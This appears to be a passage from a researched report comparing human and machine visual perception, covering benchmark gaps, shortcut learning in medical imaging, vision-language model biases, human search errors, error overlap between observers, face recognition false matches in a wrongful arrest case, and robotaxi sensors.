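These models could run Python code, whereas Chen and colleagues had only shown each model the picture and asked for an answer. Code helps greatly with such puzzles because a short program can follow a line pixel by pixel without losing it at a crossing. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a copy of the data sheet for a small Alibaba model, reports that the model scored 85.6% with code and 65.7% without. Even the lower score is far above January's best result from an openly available model, which was 22.2%. That model, also from Alibaba, had almost nine times as many weights.

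### How the choice of questions affects the gap

Some tests exaggerate the gap because their makers look for questions that models get wrong. Suppose a model gets half of all questions of a certain kind right, more or less at random. If a researcher keeps only the ones it got wrong, the model scores zero on the new test, although it would get about half of them right on a second attempt. The next model may then seem much better even if it is not.

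ZeroBench, a set of visual questions from 2025, was designed to be impossible for the models of the time. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5, using Python, could solve 46% of the questions at least once in five attempts, according to Moonshot AI. That is real progress on very hard questions, but a test designed to start near zero doesn't measure how well models see in general.

Guo and colleagues kept a question only if all the reviewers accepted its answer, and Chen and colleagues required two experts to agree independently for *Baby Vision*. Selecting questions on which people agree raises the human score. People would presumably have scored well below 93.1% on the full set of 3,466 questions, many of which the reviewers rejected as ambiguous or subjective. Neither group describes removing questions because models got them right.

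The reviewers' other main reason for rejecting a question was that it came down to seeing a detail clearly, which enlarging the picture would help with. Removing these questions may have lowered the models' scores. The 40-point gap therefore applies to questions that people agree on and that sharp eyesight alone can't answer. The gap could be a good deal smaller for everyday scenes as a whole.

### Do the gaps last?

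There is a strong case that each gap closes within a year or two of someone measuring it. In 2024, the best models often gave wrong answers on BlindTest, which tested whether they could tell if two circles overlapped or count how many times two lines crossed. On *Baby Vision*, models went from getting half the answers right to nearly matching adults in about six months, with the help of code. On Blueprint-Bench 2, which tests drawing floor plans from photographs, Gemini 4 Carbon now equals the human score.

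Success on one test doesn't carry over well to another. When it could run code, GPT-5.6 Sol came within about five points of adults on the children's puzzles, such as mazes and tangled lines. It could also run code on the questions about everyday scenes, such as who is about to do what, but scored only 35.8%.

The kind of puzzle may explain part of this. A maze has one correct route, a program can check it, and more mazes are easy to find. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 extra puzzles for their own training experiments. Machines usually overtake people under those conditions. Questions about a hangar or a queue need several people to agree on an answer, and reviewers threw out most of the ones that Guo and colleagues' annotators wrote. Training models on such questions will be slower and more expensive.

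Still, models have improved at these questions too. Claude Opus 4.8 got 23.5% right, Claude Opus 5 got 30.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 44.6%. GPT-6 Sol got 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol got 46.6%. Guo and colleagues tested all of these models before publishing the questions, so nobody could have trained them on the answers, although some of the pictures were already online. Between three and four more gains the size of the last one, 14.1 percentage points, would bring Claude Opus level with people, if the remaining questions are no harder than the ones it already gets right.

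A gap on any one test is a poor reason to expect people to stay ahead at that task. It is just as risky to conclude from a closed gap that a model now sees everyday scenes as people do. New tests every few months can't settle how fast the overall gap is shrinking, because each one uses a different kind of question. It would help to draw a random sample of everyday photographs, write the questions before anyone knows how people or models will do on them, and test new models every year on fresh samples of the same kind.

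## Why do people and machines make different mistakes?

Training adjusts a learned system's weights until its answers are right. Nobody tells the system which part of a picture to use, so it can rely on anything in the training pictures that helps. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned position instead of shape.

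Such a rule, which works on pictures like the training pictures but fails on others, is called a shortcut. The usual test can't reveal a shortcut because researchers split a single collection at random into training and test pictures, so a rule that works on the first set also works on the second. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. But a person sorting stars from moons would be unlikely to make the network's mistake, because people already know what a star is.

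### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut that made a medical system look much better than it was. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, would therefore give an AUC of 0.861. A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart, and a network trained to do so correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two.

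| Pneumonia network tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The network did no better at Mount Sinai, where it had trained, than in Indiana, so the drop in Indiana may not be the result of unfamiliar X-rays. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one. The Indiana figure is uncertain because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

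A further experiment supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues drew new training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network performed about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network's score at the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

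Other medical systems have had similar trouble. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists known shortcuts, including surgeons' pen marks in skin photographs and chest drains in X-rays. According to *RoentMod* (2025), tubes and pacemakers can serve as proxies for a disease and are often easier to spot than the disease itself. A system that relies on chest drains will find patients whom doctors have already treated and may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

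*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that finding information about the hospital in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. It describes an experiment on UNI, a large model for tissue slides, in which a program could identify the hospital from UNI's output with an AUC of 0.948. After a correction designed to hide the hospital, this fell to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. So developers can remove at least some shortcuts with little loss of performance, if they know what to look for.

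### Elephant skin on a cat

Everyday photographs contain shortcuts as well. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Those from ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, matched the surface 77.9% of the time.

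The training pictures explain much of the difference. Surface texture alone is enough to identify most objects in ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn outlines. When researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, texture was no longer useful. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified objects by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the originals.

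In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion. They note that the texture in the mixed pictures covered the background as well as the object and included small pieces of shape. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. The researchers instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. Smoothing away texture left a basic ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces left it with 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 with more modern training and 76% for the 20 people tested.

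By the paper's own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture intact, so the network may depend on texture more than the 80% figure implies. Still, both experiments suggest that the basic network relied on small local details, whether one calls them texture or shape, and that better training made it less dependent on them. The basic network kept 83% of its accuracy when the pieces were larger, in a three-by-three grid, which destroys the overall outline but leaves small parts whole.

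Some of the details that networks use are too faint for people to see. An adversarial image has been changed so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet a network gives a completely different answer. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network mistook each one for something else, labelled them with the mistaken answers and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network recognised many ordinary photographs correctly, so the faint patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and help to tell categories apart. People therefore can't always tell by looking at an image whether a network will recognise it correctly.

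### Answers that ignore the picture

General-purpose models also make mistakes because their training text describes most of the things they are shown. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on pictures of familiar things with a small change, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. The models named the originals and counted their parts with 100% accuracy. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the original.

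Poor vision can't fully explain these errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, which helps to identify the subject, average accuracy rose to 38%. When they added the subject's name to the picture, accuracy fell by two to six points. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns the picture into numbers for the language part. The classifier answered the leg question correctly 95% of the time, whereas the five complete models did so 2% of the time. So the encoder's output contained information about the extra leg, but that information had almost no effect on the models' answers.

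Memory doesn't fully explain the mistakes either. The test included grids of dots or tally marks that the researchers had made up, in which one cell broke the pattern. The models counted that cell correctly 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong counts matched the surrounding pattern. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly, but there are no results for the models of late 2026. People can also miss such changes when rushed, and their scores under time limits ranged from about 45% to about 96%.

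Expecting a puma to have four legs is sensible because nearly all pumas do. But relying on such expectations is dangerous when the job is to find exceptions, such as disease in a scan or a defect in a product.

A model can even answer some questions about a picture without seeing it. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks but left out the images. The models described pictures they had not received and reasoned from those descriptions. On average they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images, and medical questions were among the easiest to answer this way. The benchmarks included MedXpertQA, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over medical students there may also depend little on the images. Better questions can prevent this, such as those in Humanity's Sixth Sense, which models can rarely answer without the pictures.

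### From the picture to words

Most vision-language models have to give their answer in words, and much of what a person sees is hard to put into words. Try describing the difference between two similar faces. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, argue that models handle many visual tests by extracting separate facts from the image and then reasoning about them as text. They designed three tasks on which this should fail:

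- In the comparison task, a model sees an object built from a few simple shapes. A second picture shows it moved, turned or resized, and the model has to say whether one of the parts has shifted.
- In the scavenger hunt, each shape carries a label that names the next shape to find, so the model has to jump around the picture two to four times.
- In the wiring task, the model has to follow a wire from a circuit board to the component at its other end.

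One person tried the main version of each task and scored 100%, 100% and 99.5%. No model did significantly better than chance on the main comparison task. Three models did 12–17% better when the object stayed in exactly the same place, so that any change meant the answer was "different". Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini did much better than chance on the scavenger hunt. But when a wrong turn led to a label naming a shape that wasn't in the picture, the models did not go back to look for the mistake, whereas a person would. The models struggled most with the wire task, and tried to compensate with other cues in the picture.

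These failures fit the idea of a bottleneck between seeing and describing, but a model with blurry vision might fail in the same way. The classifier that could read the puma's legs is better evidence, because it shows that the information was there. Athreya and Malladi (2026) found similar evidence in *More Accurate, Less Human*, which had models pick the odd one out of three objects. None of the seven small open vision-language models did better than always naming the same position, but all four vision encoders trained on captioned pictures did. Ten large commercial models beat the best encoder, however, so the loss isn't inevitable.

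Recent models can lose information even after they have written it down. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked GPT-6.1 to list every shape in a crowded drawing and state how many there were of each kind. In one response, the list matched the drawing's 173 shapes one for one, but the stated totals added up to 188. Across 50 drawings, GPT-6.1 produced 20 perfect lists, 19 of them with wrong totals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 39 perfect lists and got the totals wrong every time.

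Having a program count the entries in the lists reduced the counting error by 71–84%. This made little difference for GPT-6.1 on aerial photographs, where the lists were missing objects.

### Why people miss things

People's errors depend more than machines' do on what they expect and what they are trying to do. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

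It also affects experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when targets are rare, people's criterion changes more than their ability to tell a target from its surroundings. They become more willing to answer "nothing there", and they stop searching sooner. Their expectation that nothing is there is usually right. A program with a fixed threshold reads each scan the same way, however many healthy scans came before it. Tests with many cancers, which are convenient because they need fewer cases, therefore make human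 readers look better than they are in screening.

People concentrating on one task can also miss something unrelated to it. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the chest for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. In the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

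The study does not clearly favour machines, because a program trained only to find nodules cannot report a gorilla or a broken rib. The radiologists could have noticed the gorilla, and four of them did.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, also fades. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. Within the first half hour, they began to miss noticeably more of these jumps. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, advise shuffling the order of pictures for each participant, partly because people tire and make more errors towards the end of an experiment.

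It is less certain that fatigue makes readers miss many cancers in practice. In England, two people read each mammogram, often in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the same women. A trial with more than a million women, published in 2016, had the second reader go through each batch in a different order. This detected no more cancers than the usual practice. Unlike people watching a clock, readers of scans control their own pace and can take breaks.

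### What the picture leaves out

Radiologists can use information that isn't in the image. They usually know why the patient came in, can compare the new scan with an old one, and may be able to clear up an unclear request with a phone call. A shadow on the lung means something different in a patient with a fever than in one who had the same shadow five years ago.

The pneumonia network also picked up something about the patient's situation, but only through traces in the image. Other networks that Zech and colleagues trained could identify both the hospital and the department where an X-ray was taken. A doctor also knows that a patient on a ward is more likely to have pneumonia than someone at a routine check-up. But the doctor knows where this information comes from and can disregard it after moving to another hospital.

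Part of the human advantage comes from how people set up the work. A vision-language model can take a patient's history as text, and a hospital could let it ask questions. The history can also mislead people if it makes them look only for the disease the referring doctor suspects.

### Measuring how far mistakes overlap

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on completely different pictures. They can also fail on nearly the same ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measure the difference with error consistency, written κ (kappa). Agreement here means that both observers are right about a picture or both are wrong:

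κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two observers would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 pictures. By chance, both would be right on 81 and both wrong on 1, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 86, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. They disagree on 14 pictures, so each is wrong alone on 7 and they are wrong together on 3. Even with a κ of 0.22, they share three times as many errors as chance would produce.

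If two observers have the same accuracy p, the share of one observer's errors that the other also makes is (1 − p) + κp. The table applies this formula to published values of κ, assuming 90% accuracy. The studies used different pictures, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Who is compared | κ | Shared errors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Observers with unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0 |
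| People and ResNet-50, mixed shapes and textures | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Two people, same pictures | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Two people, silhouettes | 0.49 | 5.4 |
| People and the most human-like model of 2026, silhouettes | 0.59 | 6.3 |
| Two networks of different designs, line drawings | 0.79 | 8.1 |

In 2020, networks made mistakes much like one another's and quite unlike people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reported values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people on a test with unfamiliar kinds of images.

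Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test covers 45 models, some of them from 2026. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of these were as consistent with people as people are with one another. The other 30 typically reached 78% of that level. More accurate models tended to make errors that were more human-like, but the link was weak. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent with people. Some models that were as accurate as the leaders made errors that were much less human-like.

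The accuracy comparison put people at a disadvantage because they saw each silhouette for only about a third of a second. People also differ greatly from one another, with κ between pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way, since some pictures are hard for everybody. A κ near zero is more informative, because observers that used the same method would tend to fail on the same pictures.

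### Asking a second model

If models fail on the same pictures, a second model's opinion helps less than it seems to. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 open vision-language models from eight families on about 20,000 questions about photographs. Their results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. By a standard measure based on these correlations, the 17 models were worth about three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Hard questions and faulty answer keys also raise such correlations, so shared flaws in the models may not explain all of the overlap.

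The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 language models on text questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), three independently trained vision-language models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the image. These cases show that agreement among models can be worthless as a check, but not how often this happens, because the paper picked them as illustrations.

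Asking a second model can still be better than asking the first one again. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 to click on the right spot in 260 screenshots, and it missed 23 times. They then got a second click, either from GPT-6.1 or from the cheaper Gemini 3.8, and flagged the screenshots where the two clicks were far apart.

| Second click from | Screenshots flagged | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|
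| GPT-6.1 again | 11 | 4 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 37 | 14 of 23 |

Gemini 3.8 was a useful check even though its own clicks missed 27% of the time. Some of its advantage came from disagreeing more often. When each model flagged about 18 screenshots, Gemini 3.8 caught 9 misses and GPT-6.1 caught 6, a difference too small to be sure of. Running the same model again catches few misses because it tends to repeat its errors. Depending on the model, 64–83% of wrong clicks landed in nearly the same place on a second try. A lapse of human attention is less likely to recur, which is one reason for having two people read a mammogram.

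The second model was much less help with things the first had overlooked entirely. Shi and colleagues also had models find every object in photographs of shop shelves, aerial images and pictures of many similar items. When GPT-6.1 missed an object three times in a row, a single attempt by Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 found it at most 9% of the time. On document pages, they found 18–26% of such objects. Both models found fewer objects than GPT-6.1 overall, so a stronger partner might do better. In cancer screening, where the worst error is to overlook something, it would be weak reassurance if two such models agreed that a scan was clear.

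## Why can an accurate face matcher still point to the wrong person?

Face recognition programs do two jobs. In verification, a program compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. A passport gate does this when it checks a traveller's face against the passport photo. In identification, the program compares one photograph, the probe, with every picture in a collection, the gallery, and returns the most similar faces. Police use identification to find the name of someone in security footage. The same program can be almost perfect at verification and still return mostly wrong names in identification.

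Both jobs use the same basic steps. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and a formula measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly reports as matches. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it fails to match. Whoever runs the system sets the threshold, and raising it reduces false matches but increases misses.

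### Comparing two photographs

People get up to 20% of comparisons wrong when they match photographs of strangers' faces, even when the photographs are good, with even lighting and similar poses, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and they did no better than students on a similar task. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had done the job.

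Face-matching programs overtook most people around 2017. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues published a test of 184 people and four programs on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The people included forensic examiners, who compare faces for courts and police, and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability. The median AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.68 for students. A program from 2015 also scored 0.68, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96. Several of the groups included people with perfect scores, but a test with only 12 matching and 8 non-matching pairs is too small to show whether the best people or the best program is more accurate.

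Programs have improved a great deal since then. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests them on photographs that developers can't see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary by one of the companies taking part, gives the results as of October:

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
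| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads at angles 45° or more apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and self-service kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best programs work well on turned heads and mediocre webcam pictures, but the typical program does not. All of them do poorly on kiosk pictures, which often show people looking down or with part of the face cut off. Nobody has tested people on these same pictures, but no group of people comes close to a false match rate as low as one in a million.

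### Who gets falsely matched

A single false match rate hides large differences between groups. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), shows results for a 2023 Innovatrics program with the threshold set to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. When the two people compared shared a country, sex and age group, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Even the Polish rate is higher than the overall rate because two people picked at random usually differ in age, sex or origin, which makes them easier to tell apart.

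Better cameras would do little to reduce the differences in false match rates between groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these differences appear even in excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training pictures included few people from some groups. Some Chinese programs, for instance, have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Misses depend much more on the photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height can catch very tall or short people at a bad angle.

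Miss rates also depend on a person's age when photographed. Grother reports a test in which a 2024 program from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, searched gallery photographs that were at least ten years old. After ten years, the program missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery picture dated from their early teens. People photographed between the ages of 30 and 60 were the easiest to recognise.

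### Searching ten million faces

A false match rate of one in a million means a specificity of 99.9999%. In a search, however, the program makes one comparison for every face in the gallery. If the gallery holds N people, none of them the person sought, and the false match rate is f, then:

- expected number of false candidates = N × f
- chance of at least one false candidate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at one in a million, this gives:

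| Faces in the gallery | Expected false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The row with 500 faces is Grother's example of a casino that watches for known cheats. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino can expect five false alarms. If one real cheat also turns up, five of the six alarms are wrong.

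With ten million faces, the search returns about ten strangers. If the person sought is in the gallery, they are probably on the list too, which makes about eleven names. If they aren't, every name is wrong, and it may be impossible to tell this from the length of the list.

When false match rates differ between groups, searches return more false candidates for some groups than for others. In another of Grother's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. A thousand searches for people from each group who aren't in the gallery produce about 200 false candidates in the first group and 8 in the second, even though the first group makes up only a fifth of the gallery.

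The formula treats a search as a series of separate comparisons, but some programs work differently and produce roughly the same number of false candidates whatever the gallery's size. An operator can also reduce false candidates by raising the threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* (2023) summarises NIST tests in which programs searched a gallery of 12 million mugshots, with thresholds set so that only 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery returned anyone. By the formula, that requires a false match rate of about one in four billion. The best program still missed only 0.12% of the people who were in the gallery.

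Good mugshots make this possible. With kiosk photographs and a smaller gallery, Neurotechnology's program missed 24% of people at such a threshold, but without a threshold it failed to rank the right person first in only 5% of searches. Investigators with a poor picture therefore have a reason to drop the threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces. Such a search always returns somebody, so when the culprit is not in the gallery, its false alarm rate is 100%, as Grother points out.

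Poor pictures can also raise the similarity score a program gives to two different people. Grother shows that shrinking a face image to 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high score with someone else's face. A blurred image may therefore lead to a high-scoring match with the wrong person instead of no match.

### What the human check adds

Someone then has to review the list. Its faces are the hardest to reject because the program picked them out of millions for their similarity to the probe. Larger galleries make the review harder, since the closest stranger among ten million people usually looks more like the probe than the closest among ten thousand. A reviewer's error rate on ordinary pairs of faces is a poor guide to these cases, just as a radiologist's error rate on all scans may not hold for the ones a program has flagged.

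When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares the photograph with those of existing passport holders and lists the most similar faces. An officer then checks whether the applicant already has a passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people do this with similar lists. Participants made errors more than half the time when the photographs showed adults, and more than 60% of the time when they showed children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

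Choosing people with a talent for recognising faces helps more than experience on the job. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers got 76% right on a test with candidate lists, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. On a test with pairs of photographs, the same groups got 97%, 90% and 82%. The super-recognisers' lead over the examiners could be chance, because there were only seven of them. Even the super-recognisers got about a quarter of the lists wrong.

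The program's result can also affect what the reviewer decides. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people compared pairs of faces already labeled on screen, for example as "same" or "different". Their accuracy fell when the label was wrong. John Howard and colleagues found in 2020 that such labels didn't change how well people could tell faces apart, but made them more willing to give the answer on the label. The effect was about equally strong whether people believed the label came from a computer or another person.

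An accurate program can still improve the reviewer's decisions. In five experiments by Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023), people did better when they saw the verdicts of a simulated program that was right more than 90% of the time. This was augmentation but not complementarity, as this report uses the terms, because people still did worse than the program alone. They did worse because they overruled many of its correct verdicts and often let its mistakes stand, including on pairs that most people find easy.

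Grother lists three advantages that people have over face matchers: recognising people they know well, telling twins and siblings apart in good pictures, and ruling out a match because one face has a small feature that the other lacks. A reviewer can also use evidence other than faces, such as where the candidate was at the time.

### Averaging a person and a machine

A different arrangement lets the person and the program judge separately and combines their answers afterwards, so neither can sway the other. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, using answers from an earlier test. The 73 participants were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people who had attended a meeting on face identification. Each participant looked at 84 pairs of photographs for 30 seconds a pair, and rated each pair from 1 (sure it is the same person)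 to 5 (sure it is not). Half the pairs showed the same person.

A face recognition network from 2015 scored the same pairs. The researchers converted its scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged the two. If a person gave a pair a 2 and the network's converted score was 4, the joint score was 3. Averaging lets a confident judgement outweigh an unsure one. It also gives more influence to people who often use the ends of the scale. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that super-recognisers do this more than examiners.

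The gain depended on how close the person and the network were in accuracy. Everyone who was more accurate than the network scored higher with it than alone. People who were somewhat less accurate than the network could also improve on its score, presumably because they made different mistakes. But when the gap was large, the weaker partner's errors lowered the pair's score. About a quarter of the 73 partnerships did worse than the network alone.

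Phillips and colleagues therefore tried a rule that averages the two only if the person's AUC is within a certain distance of the network's. Otherwise, the network decides alone. They chose the distance that gave the best overall result, and repeated the analysis on the 184 people from the 2018 test, with the best program from that test:

| | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
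| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close enough to the machine | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest useful gap | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Lowest human AUC that still helped | 0.855 | 0.770 |

In the second test, adding a person every time made the results worse than using the machine alone, but leaving out the weakest people made them better. Test scores are a better guide than job titles to who should be left out, since some novices do better than some experts. On the first test, well-chosen pairs of people without a machine did about as well as the machine combined with selected people, but on the second they did worse.

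The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same answers on which they measured the benefit. The two cut-offs also differ by a factor of two, so an agency would have to test its own staff and software rather than adopt either one. Both programs are old, and fewer people would come close enough to the accuracy of today's best programs to help, at least on clear photographs. Rating separate pairs is also easier than checking a list of look-alikes, so the benefit for police searches remains unknown.

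### From a phone picture to an arrest

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. He is one of at least 15 people in the United States whom police have wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Much of what is known about the investigation comes from his June 2026 lawsuit, and the police may dispute it.

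The trouble began with a poor probe image. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes how an officer photographed security footage on a screen with his phone instead of taking a copy. The pictures were grainy, and the man's face was turned and partly in shadow. An investigator first compared them with booking photographs and the sex offender registry and found no match.

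The next search used a system run by the Pinellas County sheriff, with a gallery that has held tens of millions of Florida mugshots and driving licence photographs. The system listed Dillon as a possible match, and the police report gave the software's confidence as 93%. That figure can mislead because a similarity score measures how alike two pictures are and can't show whether the man in the footage was in the gallery. With so many faces to search, the system was likely to find a close look-alike even if the man's own photograph wasn't there.

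The investigator then searched licence plate reader records for Dillon's vehicles and found no sign of them in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. The man in the footage had been collecting food ordered in advance, so the restaurant might have had his name and payment details. The manager had also recognised him as a regular customer. According to the lawsuit, police never asked for the order records or searched for footage of his earlier visits.

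Instead, a witness picked Dillon from a line-up of photographs. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition* explains the lawsuit's objection to this step. Police fill a line-up with people who roughly resemble the culprit, but software had chosen Dillon from millions because he looked so much like the culprit, so a witness would be likely to pick him even though he was innocent. The line-up seemed to confirm the match, but it mostly repeated the same comparison of faces. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky held in a different case that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match alone. A line-up like Dillon's could appear to meet that requirement while adding almost no independent evidence.

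Dillon denied any involvement when police contacted him in December 2023. According to the lawsuit, the investigator left out evidence in Dillon's favour when applying for an arrest warrant. In August 2024, deputies arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer gave them evidence that Dillon had been at work on the day of the incident.

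## How do perceptual strengths and failures play out on the road?

A car in city traffic has to act within a second or so on what its sensors detect, whereas an investigator can take weeks to check a face match. Most of the public evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off.

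### What the car senses and what a driver reads

Waymo's fifth-generation cars carry 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, out and back, from an object 30 metres away. Thousands of these measurements make a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, day or night, so the software doesn't have to estimate depth from a flat picture, a task that general-purpose models often get wrong.

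A self-driving car's sensors cover all directions at once, while a driver looks one way at a time. Its computer also never gets tired or distracted. Even an alert driver may need a second and a half to react to something unexpected, and at 30 mph a car covers 20 metres in that time.

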